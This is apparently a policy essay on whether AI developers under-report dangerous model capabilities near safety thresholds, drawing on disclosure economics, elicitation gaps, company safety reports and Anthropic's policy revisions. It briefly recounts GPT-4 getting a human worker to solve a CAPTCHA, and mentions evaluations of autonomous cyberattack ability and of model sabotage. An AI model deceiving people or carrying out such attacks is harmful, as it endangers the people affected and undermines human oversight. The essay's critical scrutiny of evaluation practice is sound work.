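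Biological capability does have some buyers, because drug companies want models that can design proteins and plan experiments. A model that does these things well probably also knows more that would be useful for a weapon, so a developer that advertises these skills gives officials a reason to ask about weapons. The developer can still argue that being good at drug research is not the same as giving a novice serious help with a pathogen, and the wording of the thresholds leaves the most room for judgement on this point. The table is a prediction from incentives, and nobody appears to have tested it.

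### One model in two versions

A developer can also change how much it loses by admitting a capability. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) describes one underlying model that the company offers in two versions. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations with beneficial uses in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

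Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for the restricted version, lists results in the sensitive fields as selling points. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, up from 78.3% for its predecessor, and 85.1% on a protein-design test, up from 79.1%. The two versions of 5.2 cost the same.

If Anthropic sold only the safeguarded version, admitting the danger would lose it sales to security firms, because the safeguards would remove much of the skill those firms want to buy. With two versions, it can sell that skill to vetted customers and a safer product to everyone else. It also has a reason to publish high scores, since they explain why it restricts Mythos and show customers why they should apply for access. The safeguards don't seem to hurt its sales to ordinary users much. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it said that they intervened in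 under 5% of sessions on average, passing the question to a weaker model.

None of the benchmarks on the product page measures help with weapons. This is not evidence of concealment, because an honest company would also leave such a test off an advertisement, since safety results belong in the system card. The omission does fit the prediction, though, because vetted security teams will pay for a model that can break into networks, while there is no comparable market of vetted customers for help with a pathogen.

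Selling two versions may also give a developer a strong reason to overstate its safeguards, even if it has little reason to understate its model's abilities. Once it is frank about those abilities, it needs officials to believe that the safeguards on the public version work. In its June statement, Anthropic defended these safeguards at length, writing that testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat them and that none had found a universal jailbreak.

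### Does danger itself sell?

Some critics think AI companies exaggerate how dangerous their models are in order to advertise how powerful they are. If so, under-reporting would be much less of a worry, even in biology, because a model that could help make a pathogen sounds impressive.

In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus describes a routine of "scare, hype, release" that goes back to 2019, when OpenAI at first withheld its GPT-2 model as too dangerous. He can point to Anthropic, which judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for its Mythos model, then released a public version less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic says it built the missing safeguards in the meantime. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with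 fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), sees a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that distracts people from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) suggests that companies volunteer stories of dangerous capability because they are excellent advertising. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 included a much-repeated story about the model getting a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it, but left out the prompts and help that the testers had given. This made the model look more independent than it was. The advertising explanation was stronger when GPT-4 came out in 2023, because California now requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments.

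The best reply is that outsiders have confirmed some of the capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with no model to sell, tested an early version of Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported "a step up over previous frontier models", with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps. The Decoder noted that the simulations had no active defenders or security software, and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not tell whether it would get into a well-defended one. These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable, but not every fear about it.

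When an AI company issues a warning, outsiders often can't tell at first whether it is exaggerated, because the leading companies work with new models weeks before the public sees them (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, insisted that people who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade and that this was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replied that a sincere warning can still work as advertising, at a time when OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares at trillion-dollar valuations.

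Serazio is probably right about that, but broad warnings and test results have different consequences. A finding that a particular model gives novices serious help with a virus can delay its launch, while a chief executive's talk of extinction triggers no safeguards. The same company could therefore exaggerate the dangers of AI in general and still give its own model the benefit of the doubt on a virology test. So we can learn little from evidence of hype about whether developers report honestly close to a threshold.

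### What silence reveals

A developer might also disclose because staying silent would look worse. If people can prove what they know, a sceptical audience will assume anyone who stays silent is hiding something bad. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (Jiang, 2019) traces this argument to 1981 papers by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose three developers have models with danger scores of 20, 50 and 80, and each can prove its score. A regulator knows the three scores but not which developer has which. It delays each launch by one day for every point of danger it expects.

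| Scores disclosed so far | What the regulator expects from a silent developer | Who gains by disclosing next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50, the average of all three | The developer with 20 |
| 20 | 65, the average of 50 and 80 | The developer with 50 |
| 20 and 50 | 80 | Nobody |

The developer with a score of 80 gains nothing by disclosing it or staying silent, because the regulator has worked it out. Through this process, which economists call unravelling, the regulator learns every developer's score without forcing anyone to disclose.

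Unravelling fails if a developer might have nothing to disclose, a case Ronald Dye analysed in 1985. Suppose there are now 60 developers, 20 with each score, and half of each group have tested their models, but the regulator can't tell which. Developers that found a score of 20 or 50 disclose it. The ten that found a score of 80 stay silent, as do the 30 that haven't tested, whose scores average 50. The 40 silent developers average 57.5, so each waits 57.5 days, and a developer that hides a score of 80 saves 22.5 days. If nine in ten developers had tested, the silent ones would average 72.5 and hiding an 80 would save only 7.5 days. So a regulator learns more from silence when it knows that most developers have tested.

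The standard argument also assumes that a developer can prove a low score, but AI tests give only a lower bound on capability. The developer with 80 could run a weak test, report 20 and look just as safe. Customers don't have this problem because they look for high scores, which are much harder to fake. They can reasonably assume that a developer that publishes no coding results has poor ones. Unravelling should therefore work better for skills that customers want than for dangers that regulators want to rule out.

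Large developers in California can't stay completely silent, but readers of a system card still don't know how many tests the company ran. Investors in Jiang's main example, a new hedge fund, have a similar problem. The fund trades privately before it opens to them, and they don't know when it started, so the manager can leave out the earliest weeks. Jiang proved that some managers will still include early losses. If every fund with a poor record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that a fund with slightly more bad weeks than good ones would do better to show every week. Jiang also describes a model by Wioletta Dziuda in which some people always tell the whole truth and others admit a few unfavourable facts to resemble them. By the same reasoning, a system card that contains some alarming results may still leave out worse ones.

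Unravelling also requires a regulator that can act on its suspicions. California's law gives officials no power to treat a model as dangerous because its developer has reported too little about it.

### Would repeated approvals keep developers honest?

A licensing system would give officials that power, because a developer that provided no evidence would get no approval. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a system for advanced AI, modelled on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. The developer would need authorisation before it trained a large model. During training, the regulator would specify the requirements for release and the developer would plan a set of experiments to meet each one. The regulator would then know which tests to expect, so a developer couldn't hide a bad result by pretending it had never run the test. *Certified Safe* recommends that any system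 of AI regulation at least consider approvals as a way to promote transparency and compliance.

Approvals may also encourage honesty because developers release new models every few months and would have to return to the same regulator each time. A company that lied about one model would put its next ones at risk. But the ratchet effect also depends on repeated dealings, since the regulator can respond to an honest answer about one model by setting stricter requirements for the next.

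Which effect is stronger depends partly on how likely the regulator is to detect concealment. Suppose each further approval a developer needs adds 10 to what it later loses by having been candid, and 40 to the penalty if the regulator catches it concealing something. If the chance of being caught is 20%, the extra penalty averages 8, which is less than 10, so repeated approvals make concealment more attractive. At 30%, the extra penalty averages 12 and repeated approvals make concealment less attractive, so they can't replace good detection.

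*Certified Safe* counts only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, but that excludes the 346 people who died in 2018 and 2019 when two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, flown by Indonesian and Ethiopian airlines, crashed. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, software that could push the plane's nose down, although a jury later acquitted the one whom prosecutors charged. If the agency had known more about what the software could do, it might have required more expensive training for the airlines' pilots. A developer would be doing something similar if it understated a model's abilities to avoid costlier safeguards. Boeing had needed the agency's approval for its aircraft for decades, and the prospect of needing it again did not prevent the deception.

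The threat to refuse approval may also be less credible against a leading AI company. Customers, and perhaps the government itself, may depend on its models, so a long refusal would hurt them too. Cooperation does not guarantee good treatment either. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the government before the launch, and the directive arrived three days after the launch.

Finally, a company needs sales approval only for models it wants to sell. *Certified Safe* lists unsanctioned use, such as use inside the company, as the first challenge for its proposal. The requirement to get authorisation before training would help, since the regulator would at least know that the model existed. But a developer that used the finished model only for its own research could put off the final tests for months, with no customers waiting for the results.

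## How a dangerous capability can go under-reported without a false statement

California's law bars false and misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer can make a model look less dangerous than it is through choices it makes before stating anything. It decides whether and when to run a test, how hard to try to get the model's best performance, which results to publish, and how much of its staff's worry to put in writing. If it delays a test, for example, it has no result to misreport. All of these choices can have innocent explanations. They are separate from a model underperforming on a test on its own, which could mislead even a developer that wanted to be candid.

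### Whether to test

In the worked example above, a developer that only suspected its model had crossed a threshold preferred not to find out. Sellers of ordinary goods can face the same temptation. In *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) argue that when a seller can test its product before sale, requiring it to disclose what it knows can leave buyers knowing less, because the requirement discourages the seller from testing.

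Suppose a model's danger score is equally likely to be 20 or 80, and the developer won't know which until it tests. As in the earlier example, a regulator delays the launch by one day for each point of danger it expects. The table gives the delay in days.

| | Developer doesn't test | Tests and finds 20 | Tests and finds 80 | Average if it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose; regulator assumes silent developers haven't tested | 50 | 20 | 50, by staying silent | 35 |
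| No duty to disclose; regulator assumes silent developers found 80 | 80 | 20 | 80 | 50 |
| Duty to disclose any result | 50 | 20 | 80 | 50 |

Without a duty to disclose results, a developer gains by testing in private, because it can publish a good result and keep quiet about a bad one. Once the regulator realises this and treats silence as bad news, developers have even more reason to test, and unravelling leads them to reveal every score. If there is a duty and the penalty for hiding results makes everyone obey it, the regulator can believe that a silent developer hasn't tested, so it expects a score of 50. Testing then no longer shortens the average delay, and it costs money, so nobody does it.

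Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, took a more favourable view of duties to disclose. In his model, people spend too much on acquiring information when disclosure is voluntary, and a duty to disclose is desirable for sellers. He distinguished between information that can raise the value of the thing sold and mere foreknowledge. A homeowner who learns that her roof leaks can repair it and ask a higher price, so she has a reason to inspect the roof even if she must disclose what she finds. A developer that learns its model can help with a pathogen can add filters, but most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have been harmed, and they don't pay the developer. A duty to disclose is therefore more likely to discourage developers from testing their models than homeowners from inspecting their roofs.

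Shavell also assumed that, before anyone investigates, the seller knows no more than the buyer. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* drops this assumption and finds that a duty to disclose no longer gives the ideal outcome. Developers do know more than regulators at that stage, because they have seen how a model does in ordinary chemistry and coding before they run any weapons test. A worrying score there could discourage them from running the weapons test.

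*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that may be fined for withholding what it learned about its product. In the model, stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also leads the firm to search less for information, so the best policy may leave some selective reporting in place. Under a duty to test, AI developers would have to look for dangerous capabilities, but they could still do so half-heartedly.

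Outsiders can see a missing test only if they know which tests to expect or if the developer mentions the gap. The May 2025 version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that Google ran no open-ended assessments of chemical risks itself, although its outside testers covered chemistry. Google also had no dedicated test for its threshold on models that greatly speed up AI research, and relied on a different test to judge that the model had probably not reached that threshold.

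Such gaps can have innocent causes. Trials with novices are slow and expensive, few people are qualified to judge advice on chemical weapons, and some of the abilities that thresholds describe can't yet be measured well. Google's admission of the gaps also counts against concealment, since it could have left those sentences out.

### How hard to push the model

A developer that does run a test still decides how much effort to put into elicitation. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, the 2025 review of company reports mentioned earlier, is by Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a website on AI companies' safety practices. He found several cases in which better elicitation had raised a score a great deal:

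- Anthropic scored Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and the previous version of Sonnet at 0.21. METR had already got 0.51 from that previous version on the same tasks. The gap between the two testers was ten times the gap between the two models.
- Other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, and on one set the success rate rose from 5% to 100%. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests could not have ruled that out.
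- Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. It later counted several attempts instead of one, and the score became about 0.72.

Stein-Perlman called these examples "cherry-picked", because companies publish too little for a systematic comparison. The examples show how much elicitation can matter, but not how often companies do it badly. Anthropic had warned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman assumed that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but allowed that there might be a good reason.

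Google's own documents largely confirm his account of the Gemini case. In the card it updated on 9 May 2025, Google gave the score as 0.73 and said it had recalculated the figure "using METR's methodology". The test was again RE-Bench, where a typical task is to speed up a training script without changing the model it produces. A score of 0 means no improvement on a weak starting solution, and 1 matches a good solution written by a person. Under METR's method, the model can make several attempts within a total time budget, and the best one counts.

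Suppose a model matches the human solution, for a score of 1, on one attempt in five and scores 0 on the rest. Its average score is 0.2, but its best score in 16 attempts will average 0.97. In most of these tasks the model can see its score as it works, which makes the higher figure more realistic. But the best of several scores also partly reflects luck. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of such tests, notes that selected scores on RE-Bench need re-testing before they give a stable measure of quality. A tester could therefore have an honest reason to prefer the average.

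The original score looks more like a poor choice of method than an attempt at concealment. Google published the correction itself. It had also used single attempts for most of the scores it advertised, in subjects such as mathematics and science, so it hadn't limited this lower-scoring method to tests where a high score would be unwelcome. And a company may want to show off its model's skill at AI research.

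The correction was incomplete. In the same card, Google still put the model at "roughly 10-30% of human expert performance" and still cited its poor typical result as evidence that it couldn't greatly speed up AI research. Google also still concluded that the model was below the threshold. The score of 0.73 did not reach the alert level for this test, which Google had set above human expert performance because the tasks are short and need little background knowledge. But the card didn't give the alert level, so readers could not work out why a nearly fivefold increase hadn't changed the conclusion.

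Google's testing had improved by November 2025, when Google published its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*. Gemini 3 Pro got 16 attempts at each research task and between 10 and 200 at each cybersecurity challenge, and Google counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded. Google credited the model with 11 of the 12 hardest challenges in its existing set. It included two that the model had solved by an unintended shortcut, because experts thought the model could probably have solved them properly. A developer trying to keep the score down could easily have excluded those two. But Google still described the AI research score as "substantially below" its alert level without saying what that level was.

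Google also ran its full set of biology tests on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro and only limited tests on the final one. This is understandable when tests take weeks and training continues until shortly before launch, but it would also suit a developer that wanted to test a model before its last improvements. Google said its general tests had found no material change between the versions, which outsiders can't check without access to the earlier one.

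Developers should know that good elicitation matters, since the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, lists it among the things that make a capability assessment valid. METR (2025) has published framework text, aligned with the EU's Code of Practice, that calls for "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques". Even so, a well-meaning tester may run out of time, give the model the wrong tools, or fail to notice that it stopped early or put a correct answer in the wrong format.

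Outsiders can detect weak elicitation when the test is public and they have access to the model, as METR and the researchers who repeated Meta's tests did. This is much harder in biology, where developers keep many tests secret and the released models refuse dangerous questions. Biology is probably also the field where developers have the most to gain from weak elicitation.

### Which results to publish

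A missing report is the easiest omission to notice. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a safety report. Two weeks later, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) described the omission as an apparent breach of promises made to the American government and at international summits. The first version of Google's model card appeared on 16 April and promised a report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025) quoted an expert on AI governance who called the card "meager". By 9 May, when people had been using the model for weeks, Google had published the test results. They included an early warning in cybersecurity, because the model had scored above an alert level that Google sets well below the threshold itself.

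Google called the model a preview and planned to publish a full technical report once it was generally available. Outsiders could see the delay but could not tell whether slow paperwork or reluctance caused it. Google DeepMind now puts its full results in separate safety reports and summarises them in its model cards.

An accurate report can also leave out what a reader needs. Stein-Perlman noted that Anthropic described Claude Opus 4's performance on three simulated networks as "generally higher" than that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without giving a figure. The older model had passed two of the three. When Anthropic released the older model, it also warned that one biology test had become too easy for its results to rule out danger. When it later reported that its Claude 4 models were below the threshold on that test, it did not repeat the warning.

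*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a standard for reporting chemistry and biology tests. It found that each report included useful details the others lacked, and that all three could be improved. If one company can publish a detail safely, its rivals probably can too, so the need for secrecy is unlikely to explain every omission.

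Companies' verdicts are often simpler than their evidence. Google's summary table, for example, gives "CCL not reached" for each threshold (CCL stands for critical capability level). *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) offers a possible reason. It models a seller that can choose how to test an asset and whether to disclose the result, and finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate. Such a verdict helps a developer because a model just below a threshold looks the same as one far below it.

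A developer can also choose which version of the model its results describe. Tests run before safeguards are added measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them, while tests run afterward measure how often the released model helps with dangerous requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of result for four models.

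The researchers had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they estimated capability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions. These cover knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that released models almost never refuse them. The researchers then used GPT-4o to rewrite the questions as open-ended requests, closer to what an attacker might ask. A safety filter classed 39 of these requests as unsafe, and an automated grader judged whether each model complied with them.

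| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The chemistry scores alone would make o1 and GPT-4o look equally worrying. A reader who saw only the compliance rates would group o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knew far more that an attacker could use if the safeguards failed. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a later summary by the same researchers, set thresholds of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance. GPT-4o exceeded both, o1 exceeded only the knowledge threshold, and the other two models exceeded neither. The researchers stressed that these thresholds were arbitrary.

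The study used 39 requests, so each one changes a model's compliance rate by about 2.6 percentage points. This is precise enough to show that GPT-4o complied more often than the other three models, but not to rank those three. The multiple-choice scores also give only a lower bound on what the models could do without safeguards. These limits don't affect the main argument that either kind of result can mislead on its own.

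Bowen and colleagues found that companies usually reported either a model's capability or how well its safeguards worked, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported only capability for Claude 3 and 3.5. Google reported only on safeguards for Gemini 1.5, and said that refusals had become more frequent but didn't give a rate. Meta published one sentence on its weapons tests for Llama 3.1 and didn't make clear which version it had tested. Google has since published chemistry and biology scores for newer Gemini models.

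A developer could defend reporting only one kind of result by arguing that a model is safe enough if it either lacks the dangerous ability or reliably refuses to use it. Bowen and colleagues reply that policymakers also need to plan for when someone gets past the safeguards, and for more capable models that will depend on them. Making a version without safeguards is also risky because somebody could steal it. Detailed results might help attackers too, though a developer worried about that could share the results confidentially with a government agency.

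### Whether to write concerns down

The people who run a test may suspect that the model could have done better. The company's lawyers may influence whether they put this in a memo. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that developers in safety-critical fields have an incentive to keep dangers out of their records unless rules require documentation and expose it to scrutiny. In an American lawsuit, the other side can demand internal documents, and a written warning that the company ignored can be very damaging.

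Casper and colleagues quote a 2016 guide from the legal website FindLaw, which describes how an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault may later implicate the company "when a lawsuit arises". They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case about the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. In 1981 a California appeal court upheld damages against Ford, and the evidence included the company's own crash tests.

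A company that takes this advice can keep doubts out of its records without ordering anyone to hide a result. Testers can raise their doubts in conversation and send the leadership a summary that contains only the score. What the company publishes will then match its files. California requires large developers to keep the full text of documents they redact, but this doesn't help if nobody wrote the doubts down. Outsiders see almost nothing of this choice, and an employee who later reports the problem can offer only their memory of what was said.

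The guide and the court case are good evidence of an incentive to avoid writing, but not of what AI developers do, since the guide was written for companies in general and the case concerned a car. Staff may also write little because talking is quicker, or because notes on how to get weapons advice out of a model would be dangerous if they leaked. Records can also protect a company. California's exemption for statements made in good faith requires that they also be reasonable, which is easier to prove with a memo raising a concern and another describing the developer's response. The incentive to avoid writing is therefore strongest for concerns the company doesn't intend to act on.

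Casper and colleagues also consider the objection that documentation could lead to stricter rules later, which is close to the fear behind the ratchet effect. They accept that this happens and can harm the industry. But they reply that policymakers would be tightening the rules because the evidence had persuaded them, and that a democratic society shouldn't be shielded from information. This is a good argument for requiring records, though it won't reassure a developer, because a stricter rule burdens it just as much when the evidence justifies the rule.

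### What weak testing is evidence of

A weak test is some evidence that a developer is hiding a dangerous capability, but perhaps not much. Suppose one developer in five wants to hide a capability and always tests weakly, while half of the others test weakly because they are rushed, short of money or using immature methods. An outsider who sees a weak test should then raise their estimate of the chance of concealment from 20% to 33%. The estimate would rise only to 22% if nine in ten honest developers tested weakly, but to 71% if one in ten did. A weak test therefore becomes more suspicious as good methods spread. A leading company that counted only one attempt at a research task in early 2025 was following a common practice, but it would have less excuse for doing so now.

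Comparing a company's tests with one another may reveal more than looking at one alone. Haste and immature methods should weaken all of them. A developer that feared the consequences of a high score would have a reason to put less effort into the tests that could trigger safeguards, while working hard on the tests whose scores it advertises. Even this pattern wouldn't prove that motive, because evaluators have had more practice testing models on coding than on pathogens.

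A lack of time or money for testing may also be deliberate. Companies choose their own launch dates and testing budgets, and a company that expects an unwelcome result may allow too little time to find it. A tester who runs out of time may be honest even if the person who set the deadline wanted to avoid the result.

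## How companies have judged models close to a threshold

People who decide whether an AI model has crossed a threshold seldom describe the decision in public, but Holden Karnofsky has. He helped METR develop the idea of frontier safety frameworks in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of its framework. When the company released the new version in February 2026, he published a personal account of why he had wanted it.

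### Pressure to stay below the line

Anthropic's older policy tied each capability threshold to a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic had defined ASL-3 in detail, mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons, but had left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. When it announced the new version, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to define the higher levels once it knew more about models that capable. It had described version 2.2 of the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. If a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would apparently have to stop.

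Karnofsky expected this problem at two of the higher thresholds, CBRN-4 (help to state weapons programmes) and AI R&D-5 (models that dramatically speed up AI research). People generally understood these to mean that Anthropic must protect its models' weights from state-backed thieves. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would reach such capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build this protection in time unless Anthropic paused development, possibly for years, or restricted its models so severely that the effect would be similar. The research institute RAND had judged that its highest level of security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, was "currently not possible".

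He wrote that declaring a model over either threshold could be "extremely damaging to the company" and would do the public little good. It seemed to him that there was "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack ...", and similar pressure to declare that the safeguards were on track. He also said he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

Karnofsky's account is direct testimony about an incentive from someone who advised on these decisions, but he didn't say that anyone hid a result, and he named no model or test that the pressure affected. He was also defending the removal of the requirements that caused the pressure, and a story about distorted judgement helps his case. On the other hand, it is awkward for an employee to write this about his company's past safety assessments. His assurance that the calls were reasonable deserves less weight than his description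 of the pressure, because people are poor judges of whether pressure has affected them.

He claims that a pause would do little good because of what he calls a "grey zone". A company may be unable to show that its model is safe long before it can persuade anyone else that the model is dangerous. A company that paused during that period, he argued, would look alarmist, and its rivals would treat the pause as an opportunity. Someone who believes this can lean towards judging a model "below the threshold" without feeling that they are putting the public at risk.

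### Stricter safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards although it had not established that any model had crossed the threshold for biological and chemical weapons. This is the opposite of what the pressure to under-report would suggest. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

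Anthropic said its models passed most of its quick biology tests, so it could not argue strongly that they were harmless. But a model can pass such tests without being able to guide a novice through real laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out whether models could do this, and the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more capable models are available by the time they finish.

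A company that wanted to under-report could have used that ambiguity as an excuse for months. Anthropic instead accepted the burden of the safeguards, which is good evidence that developers don't always choose the convenient reading of a doubtful result. However, Anthropic later judged that it had been able to introduce ASL-3 on its own with a reasonable burden on its operations. The burden was also lighter because the security standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders. Karnofsky wrote that some staff had believed the standard required protection against them, which he thought was unrealistic in the time available.

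Karnofsky also credits the old policy with improving the safeguards. ASL-3 relied on filters, and many teams had to help build them into Anthropic's products, keep their running costs low and deal with customers whose harmless questions the filters blocked. He thinks these teams would not have given the work such priority without a public goal that the leadership supported. The threshold therefore pushed staff to build safeguards when they could meet its requirements, while the pressure to argue that a model was below the threshold came from requirements they saw no way to meet.

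OpenAI and Google DeepMind made comparable decisions. In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology, though it acknowledged having no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice do severe harm. It took the same precaution in cybersecurity with GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. Google DeepMind found in August 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached its early-warning level for help with weapons. It added safeguards while it continued testing, but did not declare that the model had crossed the threshold. The forecasting site FutureSearch (2026) notes that Google lists both its thresholds for AI research as not reached for the more recent Gemini 4 Argon.

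In every case where a company acted on doubtful evidence, it could add the safeguards and still sell the product. These decisions are therefore evidence of how companies act when a high result means adding filters and accepting some delay, but much weaker evidence of how they would act if it meant halting development.

### Ruling out automated research

Anthropic was less cautious with its threshold for AI research. The lower of its two levels, AI R&D-4, concerned a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but conceded that confidently ruling the level out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

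METR, an outside reviewer, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Anthropic had based its judgement of the model's capability mainly on a survey of 16 staff. When METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews in May, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version of its report.

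Anthropic had added safeguards in biology when it could no longer show that the risk was low, but in AI research it placed the model below the threshold despite having trouble ruling the threshold out. It gained little from this apparently convenient change in the burden of proof. At AI R&D-4, the policy required it to write a case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic did much of that work anyway, because it had already promised to publish a report on sabotage by its most capable models, whatever it decided about the threshold, and it published the report that day.

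### What version 3.0 changed

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The table draws on the comparison of the old and new versions by GovAI.

| | Older policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If the required safeguards aren't ready | An implied promise to pause development and release | No implied pause |
| Safeguards already in place | ASL-3 | ASL-3, which Anthropic promises to maintain whatever its rivals do |
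| Security against state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Thresholds for AI research | One for replacing an entry-level researcher, a higher one for dramatically faster progress | Only the higher one |
| A written case that the risks of automated research are acceptable | Required at the lower threshold | A recommendation for the industry at the remaining threshold |

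The new policy also has a threshold for sabotage by AI models and leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. GovAI found no explanation for the omission.

Besides its argument about less careful rivals setting the pace, Anthropic attributed the change to thresholds that had proved far more ambiguous than it expected and a political climate in Washington that had turned against regulation. It wrote that it could have solved its problem by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Karnofsky also expected the company to find it easier to describe a model's risks candidly in its new Risk Reports if an unwelcome conclusion no longer had excessive, self-imposed consequences.

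In the earlier worked example, this reduces K, the immediate loss from admitting that a model has crossed a threshold. The public gets a more honest report but gives up a promise of protection, so whether it benefits depends on how much that promise was worth.

GovAI's two reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, thought Anthropic's promise to pause had been worth less than it seemed. They had already doubted that the company would really pause, and the clause about rivals' weaker safeguards gave it a way out. Their first reaction to the new version was "rather negative", but they came to prefer an honest policy to commitments the company would not follow in practice. They argued that if Anthropic had kept the promise in its policy and relied on the clause, it would have had a reason to claim that its model added little to the total risk even when that was false.

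Their view conflicts somewhat with Karnofsky's. If everyone at Anthropic had expected it to use the escape clause, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would have had milder consequences for the company, and staff would have felt less pressure to deny it. Karnofsky's account suggests that people inside the company took the implied pause more seriously than GovAI's reviewers did. Using the clause would also have embarrassed Anthropic, because it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk in public.

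The reviewers still objected that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may weaken their own promises without publishing more in return. They also objected that Anthropic continues to set its own goals and judge its own progress. Finally, they argued that if only regulation can solve the problem of rivals who don't pause, Anthropic should, by its own logic, have been pressing harder for regulation.

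### From "not yet" to "met"

The remaining threshold for AI research soon tested Karnofsky's prediction about honesty. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic will consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

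At double the rate, developers make two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year they use three times as much computing power as the year before and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), because the second year's worth of progress multiplies the first.

The table gives the main steps in Anthropic's treatment of this threshold during 2026.

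| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 April | Anthropic clarified that the doubling refers to AI progress and not to researchers' productivity |
| August | It reported that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two |
| 2 November | It told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July |
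| 9 November | Anthropic judged that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this uncertain |
| 10 November | It told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models |

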